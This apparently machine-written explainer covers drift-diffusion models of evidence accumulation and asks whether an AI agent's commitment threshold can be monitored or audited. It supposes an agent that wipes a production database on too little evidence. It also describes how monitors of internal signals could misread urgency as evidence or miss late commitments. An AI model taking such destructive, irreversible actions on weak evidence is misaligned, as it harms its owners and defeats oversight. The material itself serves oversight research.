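# Drift-diffusion models of when an AI agent commits to an action, and whether its decision threshold can be read for oversight

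## The drift-diffusion model: how noisy evidence becomes a choice

Sequential sampling models describe mathematically how a decision maker gathers evidence bit by bit and chooses when to stop and act. The best known, the drift-diffusion model (DDM), treats a choice between two options as a running total of noisy evidence. The total fluctuates but drifts on average toward the better-supported option, and the decision ends when the total reaches one of two fixed levels. Psychologists have used models of this kind since the 1960s to explain how quickly and accurately people make simple choices, and neuroscientists later used them to interpret recordings from monkeys' brains. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-conquer*, cite a count of more than 10,000 academic works with the model's name in the title or abstract.

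The model covers both which option a decision maker picks and when it stops weighing the options. The timing matters to anyone supervising an AI agent, a software system that takes actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money with little human involvement. Such an agent may read files and reason for some time before it deletes a database. If it committed to the deletion at an identifiable moment, and a measurable quantity climbed toward a limit before then, an overseer could watch that quantity and intervene in time. The DDM is the most exact version of this idea anyone has, though it was developed for people and animals doing very simple tasks.

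### The random-dot task

The standard small task is to judge which way some dots are moving. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) describe the usual set-up in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*. An observer watches a field of flickering dots, some of which move together to the left or right while the computer keeps replotting the others at random positions. The observer reports the direction with an eye movement or a key press whenever they feel ready. The experimenter sets the difficulty by changing the share of dots that move together, called the coherence. Most people see the direction easily at 50% coherence, but at 5% a single instant of the display reveals almost nothing, so the observer has to combine many instants to do better than guessing.

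Palmer and colleagues use data from two monkeys as their opening example. As coherence increased from zero to the highest levels, the monkeys' accuracy rose from chance to perfect and their response times shortened. Any theory of the task has to account for both changes.

The subject must be free to choose when to respond. Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, distinguish this free-response design from one they call interrogation, in which the subject must answer at a signal. Under interrogation the experimenter sets the response time, so the data show how much evidence the subject had by then, but not when the subject would have stopped unprompted.

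### Wald's test: adding up log-odds

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how an observer should combine many weak clues, and when the total is good enough to decide, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). His procedure is now known as the sequential probability ratio test. Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, had arrived at much the same method during the war, and their version makes a good worked example. *Banburismus and the Brain* (Gold and Shadlen, 2002) describes how they used it.

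The codebreakers needed to know whether two intercepted messages came from Enigma cipher machines in the same configuration. They compared the messages letter by letter. If the configurations differed, two letters matched by chance one time in 26. If they were the same, letters matched about one time in 13, as often as in two ordinary German texts. A match was therefore twice as likely if the configurations were the same than if they differed, and a mismatch was slightly less likely, by a factor of 24/25.

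To combine clues, you multiply these factors or, more conveniently, add their logarithms. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the sum is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of how many times likelier one hypothesis is than the other. Turing's team used base-ten logarithms and called the units bans. Each match adds 0.30 bans and each mismatch subtracts about 0.018. The codebreakers kept adding until the total reached a positive barrier ("same") or a negative one ("different"), then moved on to the next pair of messages. Barriers at 2 bans gave odds of about 100 to 1 that the verdict was right. When the configurations really were the same, each pair of letters added only about 0.007 bans on average, so reaching a verdict at that standard took about 300 pairs.

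Here, the height of the barrier alone determines the accuracy. A total of 2 bans is equally strong evidence whichever letters produced it and however long they took. The quality of the clues affects only how long the codebreaker waits. A companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), describes the same idea in practical terms. The investigator chooses acceptable risks of error, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough to stay within them.

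Written generally, if y₁, y₂, … are independent observations, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of each observation under the two hypotheses, the running total after n observations is

Lₙ = Lₙ₋₁ + log [p₁(yₙ) / p₂(yₙ)], with L₀ = 0.

Sampling continues while Lₙ lies between the two limits. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that the decision maker knows both probability distributions. These assumptions are strong for a laboratory task and much stronger for an agent deciding whether to send an email.

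### From a running total to a drifting path

Make the pieces of evidence smaller and more frequent, and the stepwise total turns into a continuous path. In that limit, as Bogacz and colleagues show, Wald's test becomes the drift-diffusion model:

dX = v dt + s dW, with boundaries at +B and −B.

X is the decision variable, the running total of the evidence so far. Over a short time dt, it changes by a steady amount, v dt, plus random noise, s dW, which has mean zero and variance s² dt. The decision ends when X first reaches a boundary, with +B producing one choice and −B the other.

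The drift rate v represents the quality of the evidence. In the dot task, it is zero at zero coherence and rises with coherence. The noise s represents the variation in evidence from one instant to the next, whether it comes from the display or the observer's nervous system. Without boundaries, the path after time t has an average position of vt and a standard deviation of s√t. The average grows faster than the standard deviation, which is the whole reason for waiting. With v = 0.5 and s = 1, the average after one unit of time is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so the evidence is close to useless. After 16 units, the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 4.

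Evidence in this model has no natural unit. Double v, s and B together and every choice and every response time stays the same, so researchers usually fix one of the three, and the formulas below take s = 1. (Conventions differ in other ways too. Many psychologists put the lower boundary at 0 and the upper one at a, which makes their a equal to 2B.)

The model has two more parameters. A starting bias places X nearer one boundary before any evidence arrives. Non-decision time is the part of the response time spent getting the image from the eye to wherever the evidence accumulates, and then moving the finger. It delays every response but doesn't affect the choice.

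### Trading speed for accuracy

For unit noise and no starting bias, Bogacz and colleagues give two short formulas:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−2vB))

mean decision time = (B/v) tanh(vB)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which climbs from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows.

Both formulas can be derived in a few steps. If an observer knows that the drift is either +v or −v, then when the path is at X, the observer's log-odds in favour of the positive drift are exactly 2vX, using natural logarithms. At the boundary B the log-odds are 2vB, and converting them to a probability gives the accuracy formula, as it did for the codebreakers. The time formula comes from the mean position of X at the moment of stopping. X advances by v per unit of time on average, so this mean position equals v times the mean decision time. Because X can stop only at +B or −B, the mean position also equals B times the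 difference between the share of correct choices and the share of errors, which is B tanh(vB). Dividing by v gives the mean decision time.

With a drift rate of 0.5, three boundaries give these results:

| Boundary B | Accuracy | Odds of being right | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 3.05 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 | 5.43 |

Raising the boundary B from 1 to 2 increases accuracy by 15 percentage points and adds about 2.1 units of decision time. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds slightly more time than that but increases accuracy by only 7 points. The best value of B depends on how much harm errors and delays cause, which the equation doesn't include.

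Stopping at a boundary also takes less time on average than stopping at a fixed time, for the same accuracy. The observer with boundaries at ±2 reaches 88% accuracy in an average of 3.05 units. An observer who always waits the same length of time, then chooses according to which side of zero X is on, would need about 5.6 units to be as accurate. Boundaries save time because the observer can decide sooner on trials where the evidence happens to be clear early.

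If B stays at 2 and the drift rate changes, accuracy and speed rise or fall together. On an easier problem, with v = 1, accuracy is 98% and the mean time is 1.93. On a harder one, with v = 0.25, accuracy drops to 73% and the mean time grows to 3.70. An observer who knew only that the total had reached 2 could not tell whether the choice had a 98% or a 73% chance of being correct. A boundary on raw evidence therefore corresponds to a fixed degree of certainty only if the difficulty is also fixed. Turing's barrier avoided this problem because his team knew how much each clue was worth and measured the total directly in log-odds.

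A starting bias can help when one option is right more often than the other, though it is easy to mistake for a defect. With v = 0.5 and B = 2 as before, the path can start at +1 instead of 0. When the favoured option is right, accuracy rises from 88% to 97% and the mean time falls to about 1.7. When it is wrong, accuracy falls to 64% and the mean time rises slightly, to about 3.2. If both options are right equally often, the bias lowers overall accuracy. If the favoured option is right three times in four, overall accuracy is 89% and the mean time is 2.1, so the observer decides in almost a third less time with no loss of accuracy. A start of +1 is close to ideal in that case, since prior odds of 3 to 1 equal log 3, or about 1.1, on the log-odds scale.

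### What the model explains in people

The parameters are only labels unless experimenters can change them one at a time. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, tried to do this with the dot task in three experiments on university students.

In the first experiment, 15 students judged displays at six levels of coherence from 5% to 50%. As coherence rose, accuracy rose from 58% to 94% and mean response time fell from about 660 milliseconds to about 550. Ratcliff and McKoon fitted the model to all six levels, giving each its own drift rate and keeping every other parameter the same. The fit had to match the spread of response times as well as the averages, which is a harder test. Lower coherence slowed the quickest responses by less than 40 milliseconds but the slowest by as much as 300, and lowering the drift rate has the same effect in the model. The estimated non-decision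 time was about 420 milliseconds, which is most of the mean response time at every level of coherence.

In the second experiment, Ratcliff and McKoon told 14 students to be fast in some blocks of trials and accurate in others. Median response times differed by 120 to 200 milliseconds, while accuracy differed by 6 percentage points at most. They could account for the whole difference by setting the boundaries about 40% farther apart under the accuracy instruction, with the drift rates unchanged. In the third experiment, one direction was correct on 75% of trials, and they told the 17 students so. The fitted starting point moved closer to the boundary for the more likely direction, to about a third of the way from that boundary to the other. This shift explained most of the change in behaviour.

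These are good results for the model, but the fits are to averages over students, and in the third experiment they were systematically off for some of the slowest errors.

Palmer and colleagues examined the link between the two curves. In the DDM, one drift rate drives both accuracy and response time, so the two can't be fitted separately. When accuracy is 75%, mean response time must lie 91% of the way from its fastest value to its slowest. They express this constraint as a ratio. The coherence at which response time is halfway between its extremes should be about 3.5 times the coherence at which accuracy is halfway between chance and perfect. A rival model, in which the observer adds nothing up and responds as soon as one momentary sample is strong enough, can give a ratio of 1. Both models contain a threshold but only the DDM accumulates evidence, so finding a threshold in a system does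 not show that the system has been adding up evidence. Palmer and colleagues report that their observers' speed and accuracy were as closely coupled as the diffusion model requires.

A well-known failure of the simple model is that, with symmetric boundaries and a fixed drift rate, it predicts the same average time for errors and correct responses, which real data almost never show. The usual fix is to let the drift rate vary from trial to trial. Ratcliff and McKoon illustrate this with two kinds of trial. On the easier kind, responses average 400 milliseconds and 5% are wrong; on the harder kind, they average 600 milliseconds and 20% are wrong. Pooling the two gives an average of 560 milliseconds for errors and about 490 for correct responses, because most errors come from the slow, hard trials. Letting the starting point vary produces fast errors instead, because a path that begins near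 the wrong boundary can reach it early.

The basic model has more trouble explaining confidence. Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* that under this model every decision ends with the same amount of accumulated evidence, B. If confidence reflected only that amount, people would be equally sure of every answer, but within a given task they are usually less sure of their slow ones. Calder-Travis and colleagues come close to matching the data by letting evidence continue to accumulate after the choice and making confidence depend on elapsed time as well. Adjusting for time makes sense because, as with the drift rates above, a total that took a long time to reach B probably came from a hard problem.

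Ratcliff and McKoon restrict the model to single-stage decisions with mean response times below roughly 1 to 1.5 seconds, and they give reasoning tasks as an example of what falls outside. This limit may be the most important fact in the psychological literature for studying AI agents, because an agent that plans for twenty minutes before it acts is far outside it. Researchers have still applied accumulation models well beyond the laboratory, and *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply them to road users who brake, cross, merge or overtake. In several comparisons, these models described response timing better than a fixed delay or a threshold on momentary evidence did, but they did not consistently beat other kinds of model, and most of the publications included no test on new data.

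Some of the traffic models have a single boundary. A driver deciding when to brake has only one action to start, so the evidence builds up to one level and the model predicts only when the driver brakes. An agent that can either take a drastic step now or keep looking is arguably more like this driver than like someone choosing which of two directions the dots are moving.

### Races and leaks

The DDM keeps one total, the difference between the evidence for one option and the evidence for the other. Other sequential sampling models keep a separate total for each option.

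In a race model, the totals accumulate independently, and the first to reach its own boundary determines the choice. Evidence for "left" raises the left total without lowering the right one. Bogacz and colleagues compared six models mathematically and found that only the race model could not be reduced to the DDM, so it is slower than the DDM at the same accuracy. However, it offers a simple account of confidence. The winning total always finishes at the same height, but the runner-up may be close or far behind, so the gap between them can serve as a measure of how clear the decision was.

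In a leaky accumulator, old evidence fades. Marius Usher and James McClelland proposed a version in 2001 with two totals, each of which leaks at rate k and suppresses the other with strength w. The difference D between the totals follows the DDM equation with one extra term, (w − k)D. If leak and suppression are equal, this term vanishes and the model behaves like the DDM. If the leak is stronger, recent evidence counts for more than old evidence, and D tends to settle where the extra term cancels the drift. If that level is short of the boundary, D crosses only with a run of favourable noise. If suppression is stronger, early evidence counts for more and D accelerates away from zero, so the decision is nearly made long before D reaches the boundary.

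Because of these differences, an overseer needs to know a system's dynamics as well as the height of its boundary to interpret the value of X. If X is at 80% of B, a DDM will probably commit soon. A strongly leaky system might never commit, and in a strongly suppressive one it might already be too late to intervene.

### Networks, language models and chains of thought

The artificial agents discussed here are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a large set of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by running the network on examples, scoring the output, calculating in which direction a small change to each weight would improve the score (this set of directions is the gradient), making those changes, and repeating the process many times. When the trained network runs, each input produces intermediate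 numbers called activations. Researchers with access to the network can record all of them, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

A language model is a network that takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Many recent models write out a long stretch of working, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. To turn a language model into an agent, developers connect it to software that carries out some of what it writes, such as a command to run or a message to send, and adds the results to its text.

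A person watching dots on a screen receives new evidence right up to the response. A language model in the middle of a chain of thought receives nothing from outside unless it calls a tool, so anything it accumulates in the meantime comes from its own computation. Gradient training rewards good output without specifying how the network produces it, so the network might learn to add up evidence until it reaches a boundary, or it might learn a method with no running total or boundary.

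## Where the boundary should lie: the cost of errors, the cost of waiting, and boundaries that change with time

The drift-diffusion model works with a boundary at any height, so something outside the model has to determine where B should lie. Statisticians treat this as an optimal stopping problem. At each moment the decision maker compares the expected cost of choosing now with the expected cost of gathering more evidence and then choosing, and stops once choosing now has the lower expected cost. The boundary is the level of evidence at which the decision maker stops. An overseer who thinks an agent's threshold is too low is making a claim about those costs, even if they haven't calculated them.

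### What Wald and Wolfowitz proved

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among tests with the same error rates, Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average whichever hypothesis is true. MIT's *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) calls this result unexpectedly strong, because even a test that uses more observations under one hypothesis can't use fewer on average under the other.

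Besides independent observations and known probabilities, the theorem assumes that there are exactly two hypotheses and that all the observations come from the same distribution. It concerns the average number of observations, so a single run can still be very long. It also takes the error rates as given. To choose them, the decision maker needs to assign a numerical penalty to errors and to observations.

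If those costs are fixed and the assumptions hold, the best limits on the log-odds don't change with time. The cost of past observations is the same whether the observer stops or continues, so it drops out of the comparison. Two observers with the same odds therefore have the same expected future costs for each choice, and they should make the same decision about whether to continue, even if one has taken ten observations and the other a thousand.

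### Is 99.9% worth it?

Suppose each sample points to the true option with probability 0.6 and to the false one with probability 0.4. The lead is the number of samples favoring one option minus the number favoring the other. *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, a 2017 study of human choices, uses the same kind of task, in which each observation moves the total up or down by one. Each one-sample increase in the lead multiplies the odds that the leading option is true by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

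Accuracy of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, which takes a lead of log 99 / log 1.5, or about 11.3. The lead grows by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per sample on average. When the observer stops, the lead is +11.3 in 99% of cases and −11.3 in the other 1%, which averages 11.1. Dividing by 0.2 gives about 55 samples. For 99.9%, the same steps give a lead of 17.0 and about 85 samples. (A real lead is a whole number, so a real test overshoots a little. Stopping at 12 gives 99.2% and takes 59 samples.)

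The extra 30 samples per decision cut the error rate from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over 1,000 decisions, the observer takes about 30,000 more samples and avoids nine errors, or about 3,300 samples per error avoided. The 99.9% standard is therefore worth using over the 99% standard only if an error costs more than about 3,300 samples. If a sample is a file read that costs a tenth of a cent, the two standards break even when an error costs about $3.30.

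The two standards aren't the only choices, of course. Working out the best whole-number lead for a range of error costs gives:

| Cost of an error, in samples | Best lead | Accuracy | Mean samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 | 0 (guess) | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 83.5% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 98.9% | 54 |
| 10,000 | 16 | 99.85% | 80 |
| 100,000 | 22 | 99.99% | 110 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | 99.999% | 140 |

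Once the cost of an error reaches 1,000, multiplying it by ten adds only 26 to 30 samples, because the best boundary rises with the logarithm of that cost. Sufficient caution therefore takes few extra samples, even when an action is irreversible and an error would be very costly. An agent that wipes a production database at 99% confidence to save 85 file reads has set its boundary too low under any reasonable weighing of those costs.

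This is only true while new samples bring new information, and rereading the same log file doesn't. Bogacz and colleagues also derive a less obvious limit for a drift rate that varies from problem to problem. If the drift is sometimes negative, so that the evidence on average favours the wrong option, the error rate can't fall below the share of such problems, however high the boundary. Suppose that one problem in 100 is misleading, perhaps because a configuration file is out of date. Accuracy then never exceeds 99%. If one error is as bad as using a million samples, the observer who waits for a lead of 28 still expects to lose the equivalent of 10,000 samples per decision to the misleading problems. An independent check that caught all of them would be worth up to that much, whereas raising the boundary further would be worth almost nothing.

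Irreversible actions also call for unequal boundaries, since deleting something by mistake is usually far worse than keeping it by mistake. Wald's test allows this. For example, an agent could delete a database when "safe to delete" leads by 17, and leave it alone when the opposite conclusion leads by only 4. By the formulas in the MIT notes, when deletion isn't safe, the agent wrongly deletes the database in about one of 1,200 cases and decides after 20 samples on average. However, it also leaves alone about 20% of the databases that it could safely have deleted. For an action like this, an overseer needs to know the boundary on the dangerous side, because an average of the two would be misleading.

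### When time costs only missed opportunities

In the calculation above, every sample has an explicit price. In many experiments, and perhaps for an agent with a queue of tasks, waiting has no price except that it delays the next opportunity. Bogacz and colleagues therefore also work out the boundary that maximises the reward rate, which is the number of correct choices per unit of time:

reward rate = accuracy / (mean decision time + T)

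T is all the time that passes between one decision and the start of the next, including non-decision time. With unit noise, the best boundary satisfies

exp(2vB) − 1 = 2v(vT − B).

With a drift rate of 0.5, the best boundary is 1 when T is about 5.4, 2 when T is about 17, and 3 when T is about 44. A boundary of 1 gives only 73% accuracy, so an agent that gets more than a quarter of its answers wrong may still be using the best boundary, if the next problem comes soon and a wrong answer carries no penalty beyond the missed reward. If T shrinks to zero, the best policy is to guess immediately.

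An extra delay after each error has the same effect on the boundary as a longer gap after every decision. In an example from Bogacz and colleagues, the boundary should be the same for a two-second gap with no penalty as for a half-second gap with a further 1.5 seconds after errors.

Reward rate is a poor guide to actions that do lasting harm, because it counts an error only as time spent without reward. Explicit penalties for errors and waiting suit those actions better. People also don't seem to maximise reward rate consistently. Bogacz and colleagues discuss work by Maddox and Bohil, whose participants gave up some reward for accuracy even when told to earn as much as possible.

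Under both approaches, the best boundary is zero when the drift rate, which measures the quality of the evidence, is zero, because waiting teaches the observer nothing. The best boundary rises as the evidence becomes useful, then falls again once the evidence is so clear that a brief observation is enough. A very low boundary might therefore be right either when the evidence is useless or when it is very clear.

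### A long wait is evidence of a hard problem

All of this assumes that the observer knows how good the evidence is. In the random-dot task, experimenters usually mix easy and hard displays without telling the observer which is which, and an agent working on real tasks can rarely predict how informative its next few searches will be.

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, worked out the best stopping rule for this case. Let g be the observer's belief that the first option is correct, let a correct choice earn 1 and a wrong one 0, and let c(t) be the cost of watching per unit of time. The value V of being in a given state is the best of three possibilities:

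V(g, t) = max { g, 1 − g, E[V(g′, t + δt)] − c(t) δt }

The first two entries are the expected rewards for choosing each option now. The last is the expected value of watching for a short time δt, which changes the belief to g′, minus the cost of watching. Drugowitsch and colleagues solve the equation backwards, starting from a time by which the observer must have chosen. At each earlier time, the boundary is the belief at which choosing and watching are equally good.

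If all trials have the same known difficulty and the cost of time is constant, the boundary on belief is flat, as in Wald's test. If difficulty varies from trial to trial, the boundary falls toward one half during each trial, even with a constant cost of time. It falls faster if the problems are harder overall, if the cost of time rises, or if the next trial would start soon.

The coin-like samples from before can show why. Suppose half of all problems are solvable, with samples that point to the truth with probability 0.6, and half are hopeless, with samples that point either way equally often. The observer can't tell them apart except by sampling. Bayes' rule then gives very different meanings to the same lead of 4:

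| Samples taken (count for each option) | Chance the problem is solvable | Chance the leading option is right | Most that further samples could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (4 to 0) | 55% | 69% | 9 points |
| 20 (12 to 8) | 47% | 66% | 8 points |
| 100 (52 to 48) | 15% | 55% | 2.5 points |
| 200 (102 to 98) | 2% | 51% | 0.4 points |

On a solvable problem, 100 samples would usually have produced a lead of about 20. A lead of only 4 suggests that the problem is hopeless, in which case another 100 samples won't help. The last column shows the gain in accuracy from unlimited further sampling. With an error cost of 1,000 samples, a gain of 2.5 percentage points is worth 25 samples. Extending the lead from 4 to 11 would take about 35 more samples even if the problem were solvable, and far more if it weren't. So the observer should stop at 55% confidence, although the same error cost justified waiting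 for 98.9% when every problem was known to be solvable.

Two effects push the boundary on the raw total in opposite directions. A given lead means less after a long wait, so an observer who required a fixed confidence would need a larger and larger lead. But the prospects of learning more also get worse, so the observer should accept lower confidence as time passes. The boundary on confidence therefore falls, while the boundary on the raw total may rise before it falls. Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted such a pattern to data from one of their two monkeys.

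Economists have reached a similar result for choices between goods, such as two snacks, when the chooser doesn't know how much better one is than the other. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) show in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* that quick choices are then more likely to be correct than slow ones, provided the chooser's prior beliefs are correct. In an earlier version, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), they prove that the best boundary on the raw total eventually shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/t. They also prove that, for a fixed drift rate, accuracy declines with decision time if and only if the boundary is falling.

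When people choose for themselves how long to wait, their slow answers are often the worse ones, because hard problems take longer. This is consistent with the trade-off between speed and accuracy, in which answers improve when an experimenter makes people wait longer. Long deliberation before a drastic action is therefore weak reassurance and may be a warning sign.

An agent with a falling boundary may earn very little more reward than one with a constant boundary. In *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*, Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019) compared constant and changing boundaries across many simulated environments, and in most of them the two earned about the same reward.

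### Deadlines

A deadline lowers the boundary even if the observer knows the difficulty exactly. With three samples left, a lead of 4 cannot be reversed, and a lead of 3 can at most be reduced to a tie, which is no reason to switch. Taking more samples is a waste in either case. The best boundary on the lead therefore cannot exceed the number of samples remaining, so it must fall as the deadline approaches. It starts falling earlier if each sample carries a penalty.

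*Of monkeys and men*, a 2015 review of impatience in decision making, describes older experiments in which people bought pieces of information one at a time. When there was a known maximum and each piece cost more than the last, the best criterion fell with every purchase, and people's criteria roughly followed. Artificial networks can learn the same policy. In *RNNs reveal a new optimal stopping rule in sequential sampling for decision-making* (Li, Louie and colleagues, 2025), networks trained with a ten-step limit lowered their boundary in the late steps, but those trained without a limit did not.

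### A falling boundary or a rising urgency signal

There are two ways to build a system that demands less evidence as time passes. In one, the boundary itself comes down, which is called a collapsing boundary. In the other, the boundary stays where it is, and a signal that depends only on elapsed time pushes the activity up toward it. This is an urgency signal. If E is the evidence for an option, u(t) the urgency and B the fixed boundary, the system commits when

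E + u(t) ≥ B, which is the same as E ≥ B − u(t).

With B at 10 and urgency rising from 0 to 6, the evidence needed falls from 10 to 4. Choices and response times come out the same as with a boundary that falls from 10 to 4. (Adding urgency this way requires a separate total for each option. In a DDM with one signed total, the added signal would simply favour the upper boundary, so urgency has to multiply the total instead.)

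Recordings from monkeys favour urgency as the mechanism. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in eye movements, reach about the same firing rate just before a choice whether the choice comes early or late. Drugowitsch and colleagues explain this with a rise in firing over time that all these neurons share, whichever option they represent. Their theory also predicts the same rise for easy and hard displays, because the best stopping rule depends only on belief and elapsed time. Data from two monkeys matched this prediction. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, a 2025 study using the dot task, suggests that people also follow one rule for all difficulties.

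For someone monitoring a system from inside, the distinction matters a great deal. A monitor that reads E + u(t) would find the same value of 10 at every commitment and might conclude that the system always demands equally strong evidence. In fact its late decisions would rest on less than half as much evidence as its early ones. A monitor that reads E alone and raises an alarm at 8 would miss every late commitment. To interpret either reading, the overseer has to know which part of the signal is evidence and which part is the clock. (Whether behaviour alone can show that a boundary falls is a separate and harder problem.)

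### What an auditor can conclude from a threshold

If an auditor could measure an agent's boundary, including how it changes with time, they might try to infer the costs from it. Drugowitsch and colleagues did this with their two monkeys and six people, by assuming that each stopped optimally and calculating what cost of time would make the observed behaviour optimal. The cost was roughly constant at first and then rose, after about 400 milliseconds in one monkey and 650 in the other.

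This method can't rule out any boundary, because Fudenberg and colleagues prove that every boundary is optimal for some cost of waiting, if that cost may change over time in any way. For a reckless agent, it would infer a very high cost of waiting. The inferred costs are informative only when the auditor compares them with the costs the agent's owner actually faces. For example, something is wrong with an agent that acts as though a minute's delay were worse than losing the database.

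However long it has waited and however harmful further delay would be, an agent that can either delete a database or leave it alone should delete only if deletion has the lower expected loss on the current evidence. If a wrongful deletion is 1,000 times as bad as a missed one, that requires confidence of at least 99.9%. The best boundary falls toward 50% only when the two errors are equally bad. Here the boundary for deletion can fall toward 99.9% but never below it, so if a long investigation is inconclusive, the agent should leave the database alone. A deadline or a hard problem can justify ending the investigation early, but not deleting at a lower confidence such as 55%.

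For reversible choices, the auditor can judge much less about a boundary without knowing how bad errors and delays are. A lead of 4 is the best boundary when an error is as bad as taking 100 samples and every problem is solvable. If an error is instead as bad as taking a million samples, the same boundary gives an expected loss of about 165,000 samples per decision, compared with about 150 for a boundary of 28.

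## Whether a boundary can be recovered from choices and response times

Someone has to measure an agent's boundary before an auditor can compare it with the owner's costs. Psychologists usually try to infer a person's boundary from which option the person chose and how long the choice took, because that is all they can see. An auditor without access to an agent's internals is in the same position, provided that something can stand in for response time. It is not obvious that anything can in a language model.

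### What fixing the noise settles

Multiplying the drift rate v, the noise s and the boundary B by the same factor leaves choices and response times unchanged, so a fitted boundary has a definite height only because researchers fix s. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* gives s = 0.1 as the convention, but many mathematical treatments use s = 1. An agent with a boundary of 0.2 under the first convention has a boundary of 2 under the second.

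Fixing the noise settles the units, but it also assumes that the noise is the same in everything the auditor compares. The fit estimates only the ratios v/s and B/s. Suppose an update doubles the noise in an agent's reading of the evidence and leaves v and B unchanged. A fit that still assumes s = 1 will show the drift rate and the boundary both falling by half, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the agent has become less cautious. The agent's decisions are less reliable, since the log-odds at the boundary, 2vB/s², have fallen to a quarter of their old value, but the cause is the noisier reading of the evidence rather than a lower boundary.

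If the noise stays constant between two conditions, the ratio of the two fitted boundaries is correct even though neither height can be interpreted on its own. Comparing one agent across conditions is therefore safer than comparing two agents.

### One boundary and a head start

A second ambiguity affects models with a single boundary, like those of the braking driver. In these models, as Bontje and colleagues note, nobody can distinguish a shifted starting point from a shifted boundary, because the two affect response time only through the distance between them. An agent that starts at 0 with a boundary of 3 behaves like one that starts at 1 with a boundary of 4. With a drift rate of 0.5, both take 6 units of time on average, with the same spread.

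With two boundaries, a head start affects the agent's choices as well as its response times. An auditor could use this to distinguish a head start from a low boundary by giving the agent a second way to finish, such as reporting that the database must stay. The distinction matters because the two faults need different repairs. Changing a misleading prompt removes the head start it caused, but a low boundary carries over to the next task.

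### When the data allow only one boundary

The most encouraging result for an outside observer comes from Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the drift-diffusion model*. They let the boundaries at +B(t) and −B(t) change over time in almost any way. They prove that if a DDM with non-zero drift produced the data, unlimited data on one decision problem uniquely determine the drift rate and the boundary once the noise is fixed, and they give formulas for both.

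Let p(t) be the share of the choices made at time t that go to the more common option. Every path that ends at +B(t) has a mirror image that ends at −B(t). With a positive drift v and unit noise, the first path is exp(2vB(t)) times as likely as the second, so

log [p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = 2vB(t).

To get the drift rate, recall that the average position at the moment of stopping is v times the mean decision time. It is also the average of (2p(t) − 1)B(t). Setting these equal and replacing B(t) by the expression above gives

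v² = average of (2p − 1) log [p / (1 − p)], divided by twice the mean decision time.

For example, an agent might choose the more common option 88% of the time, however long it takes to decide, with a mean decision time of 3.05. The log-odds of 88% are 2. Multiplying them by 0.76, the difference between the two choice rates, gives an average of 1.52. Dividing that by 6.1, twice the mean decision time, gives 0.25. This is the square of the drift rate v, so v is 0.5 and the boundary B is 2. These are the values that produced the 88% and the 3.05. The observer doesn't need to know which option was correct.

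The formulas also give a drift rate and a boundary for an agent that accumulates no evidence, so Fudenberg and colleagues add a test. They simulate decision times using the recovered drift rate and boundary, then compare the whole distribution of times with the observed one. They prove that some DDM could have produced the data if and only if the two distributions match. Matching only the average choice and the average time would be far too weak a test, because a constant boundary could pass no matter how much accuracy changed with time.

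The test was run on simulated data from three sources, with 500 data sets of 1,000 decisions from each. Two were DDMs, one with a constant boundary and one with a boundary that fell quickly. The third was an agent that accumulates no evidence and has a constant stopping hazard, so if it hasn't acted yet, it is equally likely to act at any moment. Its choices and average decision time matched those of the constant-boundary DDM. The table gives the share of data sets that the test rejected at the 5% level, depending on how freely the fitted boundary could change with time.

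| Source of the data | Constant fit | Linear fit | One change of slope | Two changes of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM, constant boundary | 5% | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| DDM, falling boundary | 100% | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| No accumulation | 100% | 98% | 70% | 28% |

A perfect test would reject 5% in the first two rows and 100% in the third. An auditor who insists on a constant boundary will always reject the agent whose boundary falls, even though that agent does accumulate evidence. Allowing the fitted boundary to change slope twice fixes this, but the test then fails to reject the agent with no accumulation 72% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues describe the test's power against this agent as good, but that is true only of the less flexible fits. Small samples also cause false alarms. With 250 decisions, the most flexible fit rejects 17% of true constant-boundary DDMs.

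People get tired and learn over a thousand repetitions of one decision, but an auditor can reset a software agent to the same state and run it again, so sample size is a smaller obstacle for an auditor than for a psychologist. It is harder to meet the proof's assumptions, which are a starting point of zero, symmetric boundaries and the same drift rate on every repetition. The proof also fails when the drift is zero, because the choices are then split evenly at every moment and carry no information about the boundary. Recovering a boundary from response times alone was still an open mathematical problem in 2020.

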